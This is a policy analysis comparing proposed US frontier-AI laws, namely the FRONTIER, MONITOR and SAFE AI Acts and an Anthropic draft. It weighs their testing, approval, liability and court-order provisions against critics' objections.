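The FRONTIER Act began in July as H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and risk assessments that vary with a developer's size. The original bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would leave stronger state laws in place but contains no binding federal safety standards.

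Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A formal system with stated criteria and a right of appeal could be better for developers than telephone calls and secret terms. But it would make every report part of an application that officials could reject, which would give developers a strong reason to present their models as safe. Approval before release would also come too late for capabilities like attacking encryption, which companies found in models they had not released.

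The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would make it hardest for developers to hide dangerous capabilities. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, so they could see the early results that developers can now hide most easily. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability didn't depend on what developers knew, they could no longer protect themselves legally by choosing not to test.

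Under the SAFE AI Act, though, the government would depend less on developers' trust because it would have more power over them. The Commerce Secretary could block models and limit how fast their capabilities grow. The Commerce Department would employ the evaluators, decide on restrictions and presumably keep its power to issue export orders. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave testing to independent organizations but also give Commerce the power to block models.

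Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the SAFE AI Act for its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The administration has its own objection to all three bills, since Vice President JD Vance has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Anthropic's draft gives a developer the most protection. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and, according to The Next Web, show an imminent catastrophic risk. The judge would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. A developer could report a danger knowing that the department couldn't restrict the model under this law without persuading a judge.

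Safety advocates attacked the draft when Politico published it in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale. He also thought it would make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, because they wouldn't need a licence. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them, and most state laws on frontier AI would disappear. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company now focused on protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

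Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

The critics are right that the draft protects developers too well in an emergency, when a dangerous model may do harm before a full hearing can finish. The draft would also weaken the checks that make a developer's reports believable, because a friendly auditor is unlikely to contradict a low score. But the court hearing addresses a real problem, and Congress could keep it while allowing a short emergency halt and requiring licensed evaluators. The hearing would protect developers only if Congress also stopped officials from bypassing it with an export order.
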